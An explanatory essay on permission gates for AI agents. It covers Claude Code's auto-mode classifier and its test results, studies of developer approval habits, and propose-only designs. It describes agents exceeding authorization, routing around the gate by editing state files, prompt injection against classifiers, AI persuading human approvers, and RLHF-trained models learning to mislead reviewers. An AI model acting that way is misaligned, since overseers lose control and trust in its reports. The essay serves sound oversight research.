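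Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the harm.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. The 39% doesn't measure how well they catch danger, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, which a person can judge better than a rule can. The company would still need to check each payment, because an approved plan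 may not contain the account numbers.

### What developers report about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

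Nearly all of them (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. Read-only access is reasonable protection against deleted files, but not against leaks through web requests. Most (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

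Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Both surveys rely on volunteers' own reports, so the real rates of careless approval may be higher.

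The approval prompt often gives even a careful reader too little to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, doesn't show what the script will do. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

### Rules that users write for themselves

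A company might try to reduce fatigue by having people decide in advance which actions to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

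One group approved every action individually. In the second, a model let eight actions through and sent ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
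|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least. After statistical correction, it differed reliably from the group that approved everything, but not from the group with the model.

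People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133. Every private-information action in the simulated day went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

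Yan can't tell why this group approved more. People may have assumed that a request covered by their own rule was already partly safe, and they saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask". The simulation also involved no real money. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company can't judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control.

### Claude Code's classifier from spring to August 2026

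Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier in the August study works. In auto mode, the classifier makes most of the decisions that users would otherwise make through permission prompts. Fixed rules first allow file reads and searches, and edits inside the project folder. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

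The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own proposal, and removes tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether a job number came from a database or the agent made it up.

Anthropic had published its first figures on the classifier by early April 2026. Among 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. If those cases were a random sample, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

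In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, doesn't clearly authorize overwriting its history. Most of these mistakes were therefore about what the user intended, which rules can't determine.

At the time, Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, and arguably a step backward for those who reviewed every action carefully. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while companies on its Enterprise plan still had to choose it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode if it is available, and with manual prompts otherwise.

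Before the change, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injections 720 times, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models without it.

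### The test on 128 ambiguous scenarios

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* lists the four tasks the requests covered: deleting old branches of code, canceling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up leftover files. A Claude model judged whether each resulting action exceeded what the user had authorized, and people checked its judgments.

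The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went too far. The classifier blocked 27 of those 142 and missed the other 115, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Many of those misses were edits that never reached the classifier. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows by rule. The classifier checked the other 160 actions and missed 70.3% of those that went too far. It blocked the other 27, so it missed 64. The remaining 51 of the 115 misses (44%) must have been unchecked edits. Machine Heart counts all 93 unchecked edits as misses, which doesn't fit these totals.

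A perfect classifier would therefore have missed 51 of the 142 actions, or 36%. The problem was worst when the agent was cleaning up leftover files. If the command it expected to use was missing, it often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Under the no-bypass rule, those edits count as an open route around the gate.

The gap appears to remain, at least in part. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) still described auto mode as letting edits inside the project proceed. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode doesn't automatically approve changes to certain protected locations. Anthropic allows the other edits because developers can review them later through version control. Later review works for source code, but not for a file that another program acts on at once.

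The table shows how much the miss rate depends on the test.

| Test | Tester | Dangerous or excessive actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases of going beyond instructions, by early April 2026 | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks, by early April 2026 | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, April 2026 | Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81.0% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August 2026 | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |

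The classifier does well on commands that look dangerous in themselves, but badly when the danger depends on whether the user meant the command. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases of the second kind, so the 81% rate doesn't apply to everyday work. They ran their test before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the current version may do better.

### Giving a model the effects of a command

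A model that judges only the text of a command can also miss effects that depend on the project's files. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of what happened. Caper keeps the result if the model allows the command and otherwise restores the earlier state.

Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1.0% of 102 matching tasks that used the same commands with a harmless tool. One of those six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result doesn't describe Anthropic's product.

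Caper disables outgoing network access during the trial run because it can't take back anything sent outside the sandbox. A company could use this method to check a file cleanup but not to test a real bank payment.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the accounting practice of having one person enter a payment and another approve it. A false payment then requires two people to make a mistake or conspire. In a propose-only design, the agent proposes actions, so it must have no control over their approval. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, applies this separation to files. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area, where the agent can inspect and undo them, but only the user can make them permanent.

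Using a second agent as the approver meets the requirement on paper. How much it helps depends on how often the approver fails in the cases where the proposer has already gone wrong:

P(bad payment) = P(agent proposes it) × P(approver allows it, given that the agent proposed it).

Suppose fraudulent emails fool the bookkeeping agent one time in ten, and fool an approving agent just as often. If their mistakes are independent, one fraudulent email in 100 leads to a payment. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same email, whatever fools one will probably fool the other, and the rate could stay close to one in ten. GitHub's detector carries this risk because it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks.

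Agents can also approve one another's actions. If the travel agent approves the bookkeeping agent's payments and the bookkeeping agent approves the travel agent's, the two can pay anyone if both are hijacked. The log will still show that each payment was approved by an agent other than the one that proposed it. The company should treat agents that can influence one another as one party and require approval from outside the group.

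Delegation can make an agent's own decision look like the user's. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, which receives the instruction as if it were a message from the user. A classifier that watched only the subagent would mistake the instruction for the user's permission. This matters because *Ajar* (September 2026) found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when an instruction was in the user's own message. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the agent delegates it and review the subagent's actions afterward. The later check adds a warning but doesn't discard the result.

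Wang and colleagues argue that using one model to guard another is circular, because an attacker may be able to mislead both in the same way. They conclude that people have to stay involved, and report that none of the 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 relied on a model to judge a user's intent. That count seems to conflict with auto mode, which was already in use. Their objection to model guards also applies to people, because the supplier's email could deceive the clerk too.

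An approver is most useful when it has information that the proposer lacks or can't influence. The clerk gets such information by phoning the supplier on a number she already has. For large payments, she also shouldn't be the person who gave the agent its task, or she could have it propose a fraudulent payment and then approve the payment herself.

### When nobody answers

If the clerk is asleep when a request arrives, the gate should either refuse it or hold it until she answers. If her silence counted as approval, an agent under a fraudster's influence could get its requests approved just by submitting them at night.

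Claude Code stops and asks the user after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where nobody can respond, Claude Code ends the process, Anthropic explains. When developers build auto mode into their own programs, it also refuses certain deletions of critical files by default, without asking, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Holding a payment request can still cause harm if the supplier needs the money. The company can name a deputy to answer when the clerk is away, but it shouldn't pass the request to an approver that can't do the clerk's job. For example, if the payment requires a phone call to the supplier, a model that can't make the call shouldn't approve the payment just because the clerk is on holiday. Requests should also expire, so that the clerk doesn't return to 300 of them and approve them all. And an agent shouldn't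 keep resubmitting a refused request until someone gives in.

Yan suggests an exception for reversible actions. The system could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. This would suit moving a file to another folder but not sending a payment.

### Dividing decisions by reversibility and stakes

The company can save the clerk's attention for decisions where a mistake is expensive and permanent. The table shows one way to divide the work, with examples from bookkeeping.

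| | Small loss if wrong | Large loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Rules allow it, and the system keeps the old version. Example: filing a receipt | A model checks it, and a person reviews the whole batch before it takes effect. Example: reorganizing the accounts |
| Hard to undo | Rules set limits, and a model checks that it fits the task. Example: paying a registered supplier 40 euros | Rules refuse what is never acceptable, and a person decides the rest. Example: paying a large invoice into a new account |

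Small payments can add up, so the rules should also enforce the daily budget. Someone other than the agent has to decide how to classify each action, or the agent could describe a permanent change as a temporary one.

An action is easy to undo only if someone notices the mistake in time and the old version still exists. Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss in 40% of the harmful cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible. Disclosure always belongs in the bottom row, because nobody can take back a password that an agent or a stranger has seen. Staging worked well for changes to files. Of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. The changes in the other three stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer decisions from users without lowering the success rate.

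In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its classifier's results.

When rules, people and a model share approval, the model should be able to refuse a request or pass it to a person, but not overrule a fixed prohibition. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. The company using the agent must also tell the model which destinations it trusts. Anthropic says that by default Claude Code's classifier trusts only the agent's working folder and the project's own remote repositories, so it can block routine work elsewhere.

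The company can also use fake requests, like the one that tests the route through the clerk, to measure how well she reviews real ones. If she misses more of the fake ones late in the day, the company should send her fewer requests or share them among more people.

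## Whether proposing is itself a way of acting

The company can use fake requests to test how well its clerk reviews payments, but not how well she would do against an agent that has learned what she tends to accept. Even if the agent can reach the bank only through her, it can influence what she believes, because she has to read its proposal before she decides.

The case for propose-only AI has three premises:

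1. A proposal changes nothing outside the agent until somebody accepts it.
2. The approver can refuse.
3. The approver can tell a harmful proposal from a good one.

If all three hold, harmful proposals do no harm. Engineers can ensure that a proposal has no effect of its own and that a refusal holds, but they can't guarantee the approver's judgment. Let *v* be what a proposal is really worth to the company compared with refusing it, and *b* the amount by which its presentation makes the clerk overrate it. She accepts if:

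v + b > 0.

If *b* is zero, she accepts only proposals that leave the company better off than a refusal would, whatever the agent is trying to do. If the agent can raise *b* to 5,000 euros, she will accept some proposals that cost the company nearly that much.

This can happen even if the clerk is hard to fool. If the agent can predict which fraudulent requests she would wrongly accept, it can send only those, just as it can choose the one route without a gate.

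### AI that only answers questions

Researchers debated this before today's agents existed. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. Such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one, but its answers still have effects because people act on them. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) argues that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers to gain more control over the world.

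An oracle can have this motive without any wish to deceive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an oracle that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions, which it might do by making the world more predictable. Some predictions also make themselves true. Suppose the bookkeeping company asks whether its paper supplier will stop delivering. If the oracle says yes, the company finds another supplier and the deliveries stop. If it says no, the company keeps ordering and the deliveries continue. Either answer would prove correct, so the oracle in effect chooses the outcome.

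One remedy is to ask the agent what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. Bengio and colleagues adopt this kind of counterfactual question, citing Armstrong and O'Rorke. Asking it this way removes the incentive to steer the reader. The method suits forecasts but not payment proposals, whose value depends on what happens when someone carries them out.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organization that studied the risks of advanced AI. He distinguished agents from tools, which work out what would be best and show it to a person. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it has no "utility" to maximize. If he doesn't like a route,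 he can ask for another.

The example works partly because drivers can judge routes. They know something about the city and can see the alternatives on the map, and a bad route delays them by half an hour. The clerk can't tell from a screen whether a new account belongs to the paper supplier, and she may not find out until the money is gone.

A tool can also do harm if it counts the reader's reaction as part of the solution. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion, describes an AI that looks for the cheapest way to eliminate a patient's disease. It predicts that a terrifying report will drive the patient to suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost, so it proposes that report. The reply in the discussion is that such a system is really an agent, because a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it and would not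 use the presentation to make the answer come true. This is a useful design rule, but a language model produces the answer and its wording together, so developers have to create the separation through training or through the software around the model.

*Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. When someone asks a tool for the best plan using the resources available to them, the most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. At the bookkeeping company, the agent might honestly propose that the clerk give it the bank key because approvals are slow, and the clerk might reasonably agree that this would save time. A company can handle this case by barring the agent from proposing changes to its own permissions.

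### Options and omissions

An agent can steer the clerk without writing anything false. Suppose it tells her she can pay the $8,400 invoice to the new account today and keep a 2% discount, or pay next week and lose the $168. Both descriptions match the invoice, but the agent has left out the option of phoning the supplier, which would take five minutes and expose the fraud. The clerk can refuse both choices, but a busy person who sees two options tends to compare them rather than look for a third.

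The company can't forbid omissions, because every useful proposal leaves out almost everything the company could do. But the gate can add options that the agent doesn't control. If every request to pay a new account comes with a button marked "hold and phone the supplier", the agent can't remove that choice, although it can still argue against it.

### Competition and plans from several systems

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that people will keep using tool AIs, even if such systems are safer. He argues that systems whose actions people approve and carry out will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act for themselves, because waiting for a person takes time and because an agent can learn by choosing its own actions and seeing what happens. Companies have since moved towards agents, as he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the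 If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about advanced AI, attributes the labs' work on agents to business sense and user demand.

Gwern's argument is much stronger against human approval than against gates in general. A gate made of fixed rules checks a proposal in milliseconds, and an agent behind it can still learn from the results of the proposals that go through. Claude Code's move from permission prompts to a classifier fits this pattern, since it kept a check. Competitive pressure is therefore likely to fall on slow approvals, including those that need a phone call.

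Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects people to get much of the benefit of advanced AI from many specialized services instead of one general agent. Several services could offer competing plans, others could criticize them, and people would choose. Drexler also separates advice optimized for its results if someone accepts it from advice optimized to get accepted. The difference shows up in a small example, with invented figures:

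| Plan | Value if accepted | Chance that the clerk accepts | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier, then pay | 100 euros | 60% | 60 euros |
| Pay now | 80 euros | 90% | 72 euros |

A service scored on the last column proposes paying now and gains from any wording that makes acceptance more likely. If it is scored on the value if accepted, it proposes the phone call, and persuasive wording doesn't raise its score. Drexler's distinction is sound but hard to maintain in a market. If customers pay only for plans they accept, vendors have a reason to build services that score well on the last column.

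### A test of AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well people resist a persuasive AI. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

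The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by giving information.

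| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

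The lead disappeared when the AI had to write messages of about 55 words and take about 90 seconds over each, as the debaters did. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

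Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect the bookkeeping company, because a payment needs the clerk's agreement for only a few seconds.

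### How far this carries over to approving actions

The people in these experiments weren't reviewing actions, so the results don't estimate how often a clerk would approve a fraud. A clerk could lose her job and can check an account number against the register, while a policy question usually has no answer to look up. She also knows that an AI wrote the request, which the people in the study weren't told. A bookkeeping agent also has no instruction to persuade unless an attacker or its training supplies one.

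Other differences favor the agent. The people in the study had 15 minutes to think, whereas those who approved every action in Yan's simulation spent about eight seconds on each. Familiarity with the subject might not protect a reviewer much either, since the AI's lead was still 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

People can't spot false claims just by reading them, and this is probably the finding that applies best here. An approver usually doesn't have time to look the claims up. Checking the AI's 37 claims at two minutes each would take 74 minutes. Personal details about the clerk may matter less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which factual richness mattered more than personalization or model size, although studies of personalization conflict. An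 agent with access to real invoice numbers, delivery dates and order histories would have plenty of facts to put around a false account number.

An agent may not need to be persuasive to get a dangerous command approved. In Anthropic's test, people approved 86% of dangerous commands that came with no argument. A persuasive agent is mainly a threat to a company that has already stopped such approvals and has approvers who read closely.

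### Training for approval

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters reward what seems good to them, so the training signal is closer to *v + b* than to *v*. A model can earn a higher rating by doing the task better or by making the same work look better. When the task is hard and the raters are rushed, making the work look better may be easier. If raters respond to the number of claims regardless of accuracy, as people did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training on their ratings would favor answers with more claims.

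Wen and colleagues tested the effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. After training on approval, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. Reviewers with more time, or with tools to run the code properly, might have done better, but few approvers spend even three minutes on a request.

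A propose-only system produces this kind of training data automatically, because its log records which proposals people accepted. If the bookkeeping company trained its agent on that log, the agent would learn to get payments approved. The company could instead reward only payments that a supplier later confirmed as correct. But those confirmations take weeks, and unnoticed fraud would still count as a success if the fraudster sent the confirmation.

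### A checker without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose to check agents with a system that has no goals of its own. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, but its only output would be the probability that a statement is true. As a gate, it would work in three steps:

1. List the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
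2. Estimate the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. Block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold set by people.

Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the checker estimates the risk of a forbidden payment at 0.6%, with an uncertainty range of 0.2% to 2%. Bengio and colleagues want the checker to be more cautious when its estimate is uncertain. If it used the top of the range, it would block the payment.

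The design also addresses the supplier's email. The Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the supplier has changed banks" as an observation, and "the supplier has changed banks" as a separate claim that is only one possible explanation for it, along with a fraudster's motive. Current language models lack this separation, which would make the checker harder to persuade if it worked.

This is still a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge its difficulties. Their short-term version adapts existing language models, so it has many of the same weaknesses as a model at the gate. The checker would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get around it. They also concede that agency could return if people ask the system for plans of action. Someone who repeatedly asks it what to do, carries out the answer and reports the result has built an agent.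 A checker that only estimates risk avoids this problem more easily than a system that proposes actions, which is a good reason to keep checking and proposing separate.

### What each remedy loses

A company can limit persuasion today by giving the agent a form with fixed fields and no room for argument. Shortening the argument may not be enough. Even with its messages cut to about 55 words, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI matched the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points. But a form also leaves out honest explanations, so the clerk wouldn't learn that the supplier had merged with another firm. Nor could the agent propose anything the form's designers hadn't anticipated. The agent would also still choose which invoices to submit and when, so it could send the doubtful one at 5:55 p.m. on a Friday.

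The gate can also fetch the facts itself. It could show the requested account beside the registered one, with the date someone last confirmed the registered account by phone. The clerk then doesn't have to detect a false claim in the agent's text. This works only for facts that someone thought to include and that the agent can't edit. She can't check in any database whether the supplier will really cancel the contract if she waits until Monday.

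Competing proposals make it more likely that at least one will mention the phone call. But they cost more to produce and take longer to read, and two agents built on the same model may leave out the same option. A contest could also reward the agent that makes more claims. The company can reduce that risk by having each agent list errors and omissions in the other's proposal, with a source the clerk can open. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, so their results don't show whether a rival would help readers notice false claims.

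Finally, the company can hide the agent's reasons from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's classifier. The reviewer then judges only the action and can't distinguish an unusual payment with a good explanation from one without, so the reviewer would refuse more honest payments. To reduce these refusals, the company could have the clerk decide first from the form and the fetched facts, and read the agent's reasons only if she refuses. She could reverse a refusal only after phoning the supplier to confirm the decisive fact. Suppliers with honest reasons would wait longer for their money, and the clerk would have to review every refused payment twice.
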